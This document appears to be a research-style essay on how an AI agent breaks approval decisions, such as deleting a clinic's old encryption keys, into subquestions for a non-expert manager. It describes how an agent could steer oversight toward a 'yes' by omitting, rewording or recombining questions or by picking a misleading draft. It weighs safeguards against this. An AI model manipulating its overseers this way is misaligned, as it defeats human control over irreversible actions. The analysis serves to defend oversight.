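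## Who writes the subquestions, and can that person or system steer the answer?

In the simplest design, the agent that wants to delete the old keys also chooses what to ask, words the subquestions, and combines the answers into a conclusion. The manager only answers the subquestions, and can answer them all truthfully yet still approve something they would have refused if they had understood it. A different person or system could do each of the agent's three tasks.

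Suppose the new keys are in place and the agent wants to delete the old ones. The database and the office computers work with the new keys. One storeroom drive opens only with the old ones, and staff last needed a file from it three years ago. These facts hold in every row of the table below, and each row compares two trees that differ in only one power. Except in the last row, the agent deletes the old keys only if every answer favours deletion.

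| Power | Tree that ends in deletion | Tree that ends in keeping the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Does the database work with the new keys? Yes. Do the office computers? Yes. | The same two questions, then: Does the storeroom drive? No. |
| Wording them | The first two questions, then: Does the clinic regularly use the storeroom drive? No. | The first two questions, then: Has the clinic ever needed a file from the storeroom drive? Yes. |
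| Drawing the conclusion | Database yes, computers yes, drive no. Delete if most answers favour it. | The same three answers. Delete only if all of them favour it. |

The manager answers truthfully in all six trees. An encryption expert would notice at once that the first tree leaves out the drive, but nothing on the manager's screen is false or even looks odd.

### Branches that nobody misses

Engineers estimate risks using fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can fail. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a 1978 experiment in which they showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief), with detailed causes under each, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two other groups saw trees with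 three of those six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "All Other Problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The last column below, calculated from the published averages, shows what fraction of the missing share people moved there.

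| Who, and what the tree left out | Share given to "All Other Problems" | Share needed | Part of the gap noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, nothing | 7.8% | | |
| Students, starting, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, nothing | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics, starting, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People gave most of the removed branches' share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, those who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. An agent seeking approval would benefit more from this second effect, because leaving out one danger makes the whole action look safer.

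Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to missing branches as lay people, but their figures show a larger difference than that suggests. With the same branches missing, the mechanics noticed 41% of the gap and students noticed 16%, though only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but still didn't adjust fully. Expertise helps somewhat, but the clinic's manager has no expertise in encryption.

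In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of a cause unless something prompts them (availability), they may file it under a branch that is still there (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed what matters (credibility). Such trust would be quite reasonable, but it would leave the manager exposed to anything the agent left out. A manager who knows that the agent understands encryption has good grounds to assume that a question it didn't ask wasn't important.

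The "share needed" assumes the full-tree answers are correct, but nobody checked them against real breakdowns. If naming a branch makes people overestimate it, some of the gap comes from inflated estimates in the full tree, not from people forgetting the causes left out of the shortened ones. In both cases, the person who draws the tree affects the estimate.

### The same possibility in different words

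Naming a possibility does often inflate it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different numbers. In their theory:

judged probability of F rather than A = s(F) ÷ (s(F) + s(A))

F is the possibility in question, A is the alternative, and s is the support for each, meaning the strength of the evidence that its description brings to mind. Spelling out the parts of a possibility ("unpacking" it) usually adds support. Suppose "the clinic loses something it needs" has a support of 1 in the manager's mind and "the clinic loses nothing" has 4, so the manager puts the risk at 20%. The agent can change this estimate without telling the manager anything new about the keys. If it lists lost allergy records, lost vaccination dates and lost insurance papers, the support for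 a loss might rise to 2 and the estimated risk to 33%. If it instead lists all the ways things could go well, raising the support for the alternative to 6, the estimated risk falls to 14%.

In a mock trial, people judged "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more probable than "the trial will not result in a guilty verdict", although the two mean the same. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read about a patient and estimated the chances of several diagnoses. They gave a group of diagnoses a higher total when the list named each one than when it lumped them together. This happened in all three cases, whether they answered in words or in numbers.

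Later experiments complicate the theory by showing that unpacking can also lower an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect when the named examples were typical and a lower estimate when they were unusual. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", perhaps because they thought of the named diseases instead of more common ones. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. A more complicated description is harder to understand, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

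The examples in a subquestion can also affect the answer. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Overall, people gave higher estimates when the examples were varied than when they were similar. An agent that wanted a yes could therefore ask whether the clinic might lose "an old holiday rota, last year's rota or anything else it needs". That wording is complete and accurate, but it directs the manager's attention to rotas.

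Rewording a question can change people's estimates by a factor of about 100. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups estimated how deadly various illnesses were, with each group answering in a different form. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die, and their average answer was about 13,000. Another group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies, and their answers worked out to 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was 16,250.

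A question's wording can also shift the answer, though less than first reported. People who know nothing about the weather tend towards 1/2 when asked "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?", which suggests two possibilities, and towards 1/7 when asked "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?", which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, tested 603 Americans in a repeat of four studies from 2003. Most of the effects on estimates reappeared but were smaller. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, an editor's assessment of the replication, counts seven of eleven effects as weaker than the originals and two as indistinguishable from zero. In the original work, the wording also changed how many people took a risky bet (23% against 11%). Ding and Feldman found no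 consistent support for that, although their participants had no money at stake.

So wording shifts people's estimates more reliably than it shifts their choices, and in a direction that is hard to predict. Nearly all of this research concerns probabilities, so it is highly relevant to asking whether the manager would rather risk theft or lost records, but hardly relevant to asking whether a patient's record appears when they open a file from the drive. If the agent must ask for an estimate, it could ask for a frequency, since Tversky and Koehler found that the inflation was smaller when people judged frequencies. For example, it could ask, "Out of 100 clinics that did this, how many would lose something they need?"

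### When the agent adds up the risks

Splitting can distort the total even if the agent has no preference about the outcome. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains inflated estimates differently from support theory. In this model, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit, and then pulls the result towards 50%, because a handful of imagined cases is poor evidence. The strength of the pull is α. If someone judges M separate parts of an event, the sum of their estimates exceeds their estimate for the whole event by:

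(M − 1) × α ÷ (N + 2α)

Suppose a manager imagines ten cases, with α = 1, and there are five possible harms that each have a 2% chance and can't happen together, so the chance that any of them happens is 10%. If asked about all five at once, the manager would say 17% on average. If asked about them one at a time, the manager would say 10% on average for each, and an agent that added these up would get 50%. An agent could therefore turn a "yes" into a "no" without meaning to, by dividing the harms more finely.

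The opposite happens when the agent supplies the figures. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports that people judged an outcome less likely when they saw its probability split into parts than when they saw only the total. People who mentioned the total when explaining their answer did not show this effect. If the agent tells the manager that the risk is 2% from one drive, 3% from another and 2% from the printer, it should also give the total.

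### Would a different answer have changed the decision?

To test whether the manager's answers affect the decision, a reviewer can reverse them one at a time, leaving the others unchanged, and reapply the recomposition rule after each reversal. If the decision never changes, it was settled before the agent asked. The ten gardening questions from the trial with lay people would probably have failed this test, since no fact about weeds shows whether a tutor is deceptive.

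On the clinic's original tree of eight leaf questions, the test gives a clear result for installing the new keys, because reversing any of the three answers the rule requires would stop the installation.

For the deletion, however, the test makes every finding look irrelevant, because three findings were each enough to block it. The first drive needed the old keys, nobody could find the second drive, and the agent still needed the old keys in case it had to undo the change. Reversing just one of these findings leaves the other two in the way. The agent should therefore also report the smallest set of findings that would have to change together, which here is all three. *Fault trees for decision making in systems analysis* describes a similar tool for engineers, a computer program that ranks both single events and "cut sets", combinations of events that together cause a failure.

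Reversing the manager's preference for keeping the old keys a month longer doesn't permit the deletion either, because neither of the agent's two rules includes that preference. This might surprise the manager, so the agent should either add the preference to a rule or make clear that it affects only how long the keys stay in the safe.

If a written rule turns the answers into a decision, a computer can try every combination of answers before the manager sees the first question. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations. A rule that requires three favourable answers allows the deletion in one of them, a majority rule in four, and a rule that requires only one favourable answer in seven. A manager can understand "the agent would delete the keys in seven cases out of eight" without knowing what the questions are about. If a model draws the conclusion instead, someone other than the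 agent needs to run the model again with each answer reversed, much as the experiments on faithful reasoning inserted mistakes.

The test can reveal questions that make no difference, but not missing ones. The first of the six trees in the table passes because a "no" about either the database or the computers would have stopped the deletion.

### A careless agent and one that steers

Experts who want to get things right still leave out branches. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, which failed on several early flights because its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. An honest agent can also leave gaps in its tree because of what it doesn't know, but it will add a missing question if somebody points it out.

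An agent that steers is more likely than a careless one to submit a misleading tree, because it can choose among many drafts. Suppose one honest draft in ten omits the question that would block the deletion. An agent that writes 20 independent drafts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing at least one that omits it, and can send that one to the manager. Every question in that draft may be reasonable and every answer true. The agent may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards finished tasks could favour trees that end in "yes".

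The usual safeguards protect against these two problems to different degrees.

| Safeguard | If the agent is honest but its tree is poor | If the agent steers |
|---|---|---|
| A second system writes its own tree | Finds gaps peculiar to the first system | Works too, if the agent can't choose what the second system reads |
| A standing question about what is missing | Brings in facts the agent lacked | Weak once the manager has seen the agent's tree |
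| The manager may add questions | The agent answers them and revises its rule | The agent can answer narrowly or give the answer no weight |
| "Don't know" is a possible answer | Shows which questions are too hard | Stops forced guesses, unless the rule counts "don't know" as consent |
| A rule fixed before the answers arrive | Stops the agent explaining away an awkward answer | Limits only the third power |

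The "All Other Problems" branch of the fault trees already invited people to think about what the tree left out, and they thought of far too little. Asking what is missing would probably work better before people see the tree. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a method for intelligence analysts, has a group list every possibility, however remote, before judging any of them. The agent could similarly ask the manager, "What would worry you about losing access to old files?" before showing any subquestions, so that its tree doesn't influence the manager's list.

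The same method separates possibilities that evidence has disproved from those that are merely unproven. An agent that searches the network and finds no other system that depends on the old keys may report that none exists, even though its search may have missed one. Allowing "don't know" as an answer preserves the distinction, and the agent needs that option as much as the manager does.

An agent that can predict the answers can still steer the result by choosing the rule for combining them, even if it fixes that rule in advance. By the time it writes to the manager, it has read the logs and may know that two of three conditions will hold, so it can choose a majority rule knowing what the result will be. Somebody else should write the rule, or the agent should commit to one before it investigates.

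A second tree is the strongest of these protections, but only if the two systems fail independently. If each has a 20% chance of overlooking the storeroom drive, independent systems would both overlook it 4% of the time, but two copies of one model reading the same logs might both overlook it nearly 20% of the time. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and a single fire damaged all of them because their control cables ran close together. The second system should therefore be a different model that starts from the root question and the original records instead of the agent's summary.

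### Can the manager tell a good tree from a bad one?

Even with all these safeguards, the person in charge isn't qualified to judge the result. Judging whether eight subquestions are enough to settle a question about encryption requires knowledge of encryption, and a manager who had that knowledge would hardly need the tree. Even the mechanics, who had spent years repairing cars, overlooked more than half of what was missing, which makes this objection harder to dismiss. Giving the manager a right to add questions may do little more than make them responsible for the agent's omissions.

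The best reply is that the manager can compare two trees instead of judging one on its own. If the agent's tree ends in deleting the keys and the second system's ends in keeping them, the manager can see the disagreement without understanding either tree. The second system must then name the question that the agent left out and show, with the reversal test, that answering it would change the decision. The manager might never have thought of asking "Does the storeroom drive open without the old keys?", but can answer it by walking down the corridor. As with Socrates and the diagonal, it is much easier to check a good idea than to have it. Debate between two AI systems relies on the same difference.

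This reply works only when the disputed question comes down to something the manager can check. If the two systems disagree about how much a rehearsal proves, the manager still can't tell which is right, and may face an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The reply also depends on the second system objecting only when it has found a problem. A system that lists every conceivable danger could frighten the manager into doing nothing. Slovic and colleagues note that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They cite the leading genetic engineers of the 1970s, who drew attention to remote risks from their own experiments and soon regretted it because the public debate lost sight of how hypothetical the dangers were.

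The clinic can avoid part of the problem by having somebody qualified judge the tree of subquestions in advance. A checklist from its IT supplier would do this if it also set the rule for combining the answers. The agent could add questions to the checklist but not remove or reword any. An item such as "Test every backup, including any the agent can't reach" would cover the missing drive, and the agent that proposes to act tonight would not have helped write it.

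## How many subquestions can one person answer before errors and delay outweigh the gain?

Most ways of making a question tree safer also make it longer. A second system adds the questions that the agent left out, the IT supplier's checklist lists the minimum questions to ask, and the manager may add more. Each extra question may close a gap, but it also adds a chance for a mistake and takes time from someone who has a vaccination session to run.

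If the decision is right only when all n answers are right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(all n right) = pⁿ

If a manager has a 95% chance of answering each subquestion correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 66% for eight subquestions and 36% for twenty. Smaller subquestions should be easier to get right, but splitting one in two helps only if the manager answers each half correctly more often than √p, where p is the chance of answering the original correctly. If p is 95%, each half must exceed about 97.5%, which means cutting the error rate roughly in half.

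A simple model gives a rough idea of where to stop. Suppose that after a split into n pieces, each piece can go wrong because it is too difficult, with probability d ÷ n², or because the person is careless, with probability s, however easy the piece is:

P(a piece is wrong) = d ÷ n² + s

The expected number of errors in the whole tree is then d ÷ n + s × n, which is smallest when n = √(d ÷ s). With d = 0.8 and s = 0.01, that is about nine pieces.

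| Pieces | Chance that every answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 9 | 83% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 50 | 60% |

The values of d and s are invented, but the agent doesn't need to find the exact number of pieces, because anything from 6 to 14 gives 82–83%. A tired manager who slips on 3% of questions should get about five. The model also assumes that halving a question makes it a quarter as likely to be too hard for the person. If halving it only makes it half as likely, splitting doesn't reduce the total errors from difficulty, and every split makes the result worse. Ought's small trees don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

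### When a wrong answer doesn't spoil the decision

The chance that every answer is right can be a misleading measure, because some errors matter more than others. Suppose a manager uses a weakest-link rule with eight conditions and answers each correctly 95% of the time. If all eight conditions hold, the rule gives the correct "yes" only 66% of the time. If exactly one fails, the rule gives a wrong "yes" only 3.5% of the time, because the manager would have to get that condition wrong and the other seven right.

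A "yes" is therefore 19 times as likely when every condition holds as when one fails. This ratio is the same as for a single answer (95 ÷ 5), so adding questions makes a "yes" rarer but no less trustworthy. If the initial chance of a single fault is 10%, it falls to about 0.6% after a "yes", far better than in any of the approval studies. This holds only if the tree includes a question about the fault.

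A more tolerant rule, such as "delete if at least seven of the eight answers are yes", would give the correct "yes" 94% of the time. It would also delete the keys 71% of the time when one condition fails, because a single correct "no" would not stop the deletion. Tolerant rules suit questions that provide several signs of the same fact. For example, to find out whether anyone still uses a storeroom drive, the agent could combine the manager's memory, the date of the newest file and the label on the case, without relying on any one of them.

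The clinic could also keep the strict rule and have a second person check every "no", accepting a "yes" from either person. The chance of a correct "yes" then rises to 98%, but the chance of a wrong "yes" rises from 3.5% to 9.6%. That trade-off might be worthwhile for installing the new keys but not for deleting the old ones.

### Three people, or one person three times

If three people answer each subquestion independently and the majority decides, each piece is right with probability:

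p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 this is 99.3%, which raises the chance that all eight pieces are right from 66% to 94%. The clinic would need 24 answers instead of eight, from three people who don't share the same mistaken idea.

Asking the manager three times achieves much less. Suppose the manager's 5% error rate consists of one percentage point from slips, such as misreading a label, and four from false beliefs, such as thinking the clinic threw the second drive away. Repetition removes nearly all the slips, but the manager will repeat a false belief every time, so the chance of eight right answers rises only to 72%. Different evidence would help more, so the agent should ask the manager to look on the shelf instead of asking again what they remember.

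Involving more people also creates a problem that doesn't arise with one person. Suppose the clinic asks three staff members about two conditions that must both hold before the old keys are deleted.

| | Do all backups open without the old keys? | Is everything else independent of them? | Delete them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Receptionist | No | Yes | No |
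| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Philip Pettit extended it to groups of any kind as the discursive dilemma (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two ways to resolve it: the group can vote on the parts and derive the conclusion (the premise-based procedure), or vote on the conclusion and ignore the parts (the conclusion-based procedure). Mongin notes that the two procedures always agree when there is a single judge, so the clinic faces the dilemma only if it brings in more people.

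Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) show in *Democracy and Argument* that voting on the parts of a question is clearly better than voting on the whole for reaching the right conclusion without any mistake along the way. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the parts is still usually better, but voting on the whole is sometimes more reliable.

For example, suppose each of the three people judges each of the clinic's two conditions correctly 80% of the time. When both conditions hold, voting on the parts gives the correct "yes" 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the whole. When one condition fails, voting on the parts gives a wrong "yes" 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the whole. Voting on the whole is always stricter here, because anyone who accepts the conclusion must also accept both conditions. That makes it slightly safer for a permanent deletion, but after a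 "no" the agent doesn't know which condition to investigate.

### Do smaller questions get better answers?

Psychologists tested splitting questions into parts long before language models, using numerical estimates. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components whose product gave the answer. The researchers expected splitting to help with very large numbers that people were unsure about.

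The table gives the typical error as a factor, so an estimate of half or double the true value counts as 2.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, whole | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
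| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large numbers as about twentyfold, but they get that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The gains on shoes and trousers could be due to chance. The result for immigrants is the clearest warning, because splitting made the typical error almost ten times larger.

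People's estimates of the parts in that problem varied as much as their estimates of the whole, so the parts weren't any easier. For one part, the population of the United States, the typical person was off by a factor of nearly two. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so if two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, warns that splitting by multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

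Earlier experiments show a similar pattern. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six large numbers on which people disagreed widely, splitting the question cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller numbers on which people largely agreed, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They also reanalysed *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975), in which splitting reduced the error on three large, uncertain numbers from a factor of 18 to 5.7. The 1975 paper misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion in an example about postcards to a radio station, and later papers repeated the figure without question, which shows how little feeling people have for such numbers.

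The people in the 1994 experiment could not tell how well they had done. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who estimated the parts expected 33%, but 9% were. Splitting the question made people slightly less overconfident, but it didn't help them tell which answers to trust.

All these studies concern numbers, while most of the clinic's questions ask for a yes or no or a fact. The agent can still follow MacGregor and Armstrong's advice to split a question only when the parts are easier to answer than the whole. The manager may have no idea how many patients would suffer if the old records became unreadable, but can say how often staff look one up in a typical week. The manager already has a good sense of how late the clinic can open tomorrow, so asking separately about appointments, travel times and staff breaks would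 probably make the answer worse.

The agent should supply the figure for any component it can look up, but the figure has to be right. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to check an estimate they had been given by splitting it into components themselves. People learned to construct complete and useful splits, but false information about one of the facts could seriously bias the result. The clinic's manager is also checking an answer they were given, and much of the information they use comes from the agent that wrote it.

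### When another question is worth asking

Errors limit how finely the agent should split a question, and delay limits how long it should go on asking. Decision theory puts a price on an answer by comparing the best choice with and without it:

value of a question = expected cost of the best choice without the answer − expected cost of the best choice with it − cost of asking

The agent should stop asking questions when none of those left would help enough to justify the person's time and any harm from the delay.

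Suppose the agent can install the new keys tonight or wait for the IT supplier tomorrow. Waiting costs £400, including the supplier's fee and the risk of leaving the exposed keys in place for another night. A failed installation costs £5,000, so installing tonight is better if the risk of failure is below 8%. The agent initially estimates this risk at 10%, and each question costs £10.

| Question for the manager | Best choice before asking | If "yes" | If "no" | Value |
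|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the computers restart normally after the last power cut? | Risk 10%: wait, £400 | 80% likely. Risk 4%: install, £200 | 20% likely. Risk 34%: wait, £400 | £150 |
| Did last month's software update go smoothly? | Risk 4%: install, £200 | 90% likely. Risk 3%: install, £150 | 10% likely. Risk 13%: wait, £400 | £15 |
| Has the database run normally this week? | Risk 3%: install, £150 | 95% likely. Risk 2.8%: install, £140 | 5% likely. Risk 7%: install, £350 | −£10 |

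In the first row, the expected cost with the answer is 0.8 × £200 + 0.2 × £400 = £240. That is £160 less than before, or £150 after paying for the question. If the manager says yes twice, the agent should stop there. A "no" to the third question would make the agent less confident, but it would still install the keys, so the answer has no value for this decision.

An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early, because two answers that would each leave the choice unchanged might together push the risk above 8%. The agent should therefore also work out the value of asking both questions. The probabilities are only guesses, and agents' stated confidence has proved a weak signal, so the calculation can rule out clearly worthless questions but shouldn't decide a close case where the loss would be permanent.

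The calculation is much simpler for the deletion. If keeping the old keys in the safe for a month costs the clinic about £20 in added risk and trouble, then no set of questions about deleting them tonight can be worth more than £20. The agent should ask whether the deletion can wait before sending the manager to the storeroom. If it can, the manager can test the drives on a quieter day.

Researchers are starting to build agents that weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, developed by Dong and colleagues in 2026.

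### Several questions for one person

The price of £10 assumes that nothing else is waiting for the manager. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, each with a missing fact that it may or may not find in existing records. An agent can search, ask, or get on with work that doesn't need the fact. It can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When it has no other work and the person is busy, another search is worthwhile if:

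q × (η + w ÷ a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the person is free in any period, and c is the cost of a search. In one example, the person is free half the time, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The agent should keep looking until five searches have failed. At the clinic, it could keep checking old invoices for backup drives while its question waits for the manager.

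An agent with other useful work can be right to ask sooner, because the person may answer while the work continues. Asking rarely is therefore not always a sign of a good agent. In another example, the chance that the person eventually answers rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of such work.

The best order for the questions also depends on the whole queue. Suppose an urgent question has an answer that is probably in the records, and a less urgent one has an answer that probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should take the urgent one first. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, it becomes better for the person to start with the less urgent question and let the other agent search the records for the urgent answer.

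Wang and colleagues developed a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% lower than with simple rules such as always asking the person. In a trial with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, when the person was rarely free and searches were expensive, the rule saved 11% compared with a version that ignored the competition for the person's attention. The saving was small or zero when the person was always free. The trial had only ten cases per setting, and results varied widely between them.

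Every answer in the model is correct, so it can't show whether a long queue makes people careless. Its tasks are also independent, whereas in a question tree one "no" can make several queued questions unnecessary, which is another reason to let the agent withdraw them.

Waiting between questions can also distract people. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. The participants couldn't predict whether an agent would need five seconds or an hour. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, which often held their attention for longer than they intended. The researchers then built a side chat that let people think about the task during the wait. The 16 people who tried it felt less distracted but reported a higher mental workload.

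Eight subquestions that arrive at unpredictable moments could take up the manager's whole evening, even if answering them takes only 20 minutes. The agent should send independent questions together, tell the manager roughly how long they will take, and save follow-up questions for a second round.

### Checks that miss the defect

An extra question is worth asking only if the person's check can reveal a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Everyone was warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

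Participants left the defect in place in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far people got in each case.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
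| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came when people had to decide what to check. In one task, the program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. Someone who reran the supplied example could easily miss this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

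A good subquestion specifies the test, so the person doesn't have to choose one. "Open a file from each drive with the old keys switched off" is such a test for the clinic, as the equal refund is for the billing program. A tree of such questions could prevent the largest loss in the table if somebody has thought of the right risk. It would help less in the five cases where people produced the evidence and misread it. In those cases, the agent should say beforehand which result would indicate a problem.

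These participants knew some programming. The beginners among them fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of that difference may be the time it takes to make the fix.

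Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. If the effect is real, a tree that starts with seven reassuring answers will leave the person less alert for the question that matters. The agent should put the question most likely to reveal a problem near the beginning, unless an easier question might make it unnecessary.

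### Paying for a tree once

Ought's tree that ran for more than two months would have been useless to the clinic, but a slow tree can be worthwhile if it is used to train a model. Suppose people spend 200 hours on each of 1,000 trees, and a model learns to imitate the results. If the model then answers ten million questions, that is 72 seconds of human work per question, and each answer arrives in moments. Having three people answer every leaf question would raise the human work to 216 seconds per question. At the clinic, a single decision would have to justify the same 200 hours, and the answer would come long after it was due.

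The two uses also spread mistakes differently. A wrong answer from the manager affects one clinic, while a trained model learns the mistakes people share and repeats them wherever it is used. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the attention and skills that supervision needs, and that developers may then train models on the resulting weak feedback. If tired people approve whatever an agent proposes, their approvals could teach the next model that those proposals were good.

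The clinic can share some of the work with other clinics without training a model. An IT supplier might spend ten hours designing and testing a question tree for key changes, then use it at 500 clinics, which is again 72 seconds per clinic. Each manager would still have to find the drives and decide how much risk to accept, but wouldn't have to come up with the questions on a busy evening.

### When time runs out

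Before it asks anything, the agent should tell the manager what will happen if the answers don't arrive. It might write, "If I haven't heard from you by 9:45, I won't install the new keys tonight, and I'll leave the old ones alone." The agent then can't treat silence as approval.

The agent should order its questions so that it has something useful whenever the manager has to stop. If it first asks everything it needs to install the new keys, a manager who leaves halfway through may still have settled that action, and only the deletion has to wait. The agent should also save the last few minutes to show the manager the whole plan, since some problems appear only when the answers are seen together.

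As the deadline approaches, the agent should not replace four unanswered subquestions with "Is everything else all right?", because the manager would then face something close to the root question with less time to think about it. The agent also should not relax its rule so that the existing answers are enough.

If the installation can't go ahead, the exposed keys are still a danger, so the agent should look for a smaller step that it can undo. It could ask, "May I stop the former contractor from opening the folder with the keys?" The manager can answer that without knowing anything about encryption, and the agent can restore the access if somebody needs it. The contractor may already have copied the keys, so the clinic still needs new ones.

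In the morning, the agent can send the supplier the tree of subquestions with its answers and gaps, and note which answers are out of date. The time when staff stopped using the database applied only to that evening, but the supplier can still use the manager's list of backup drives.
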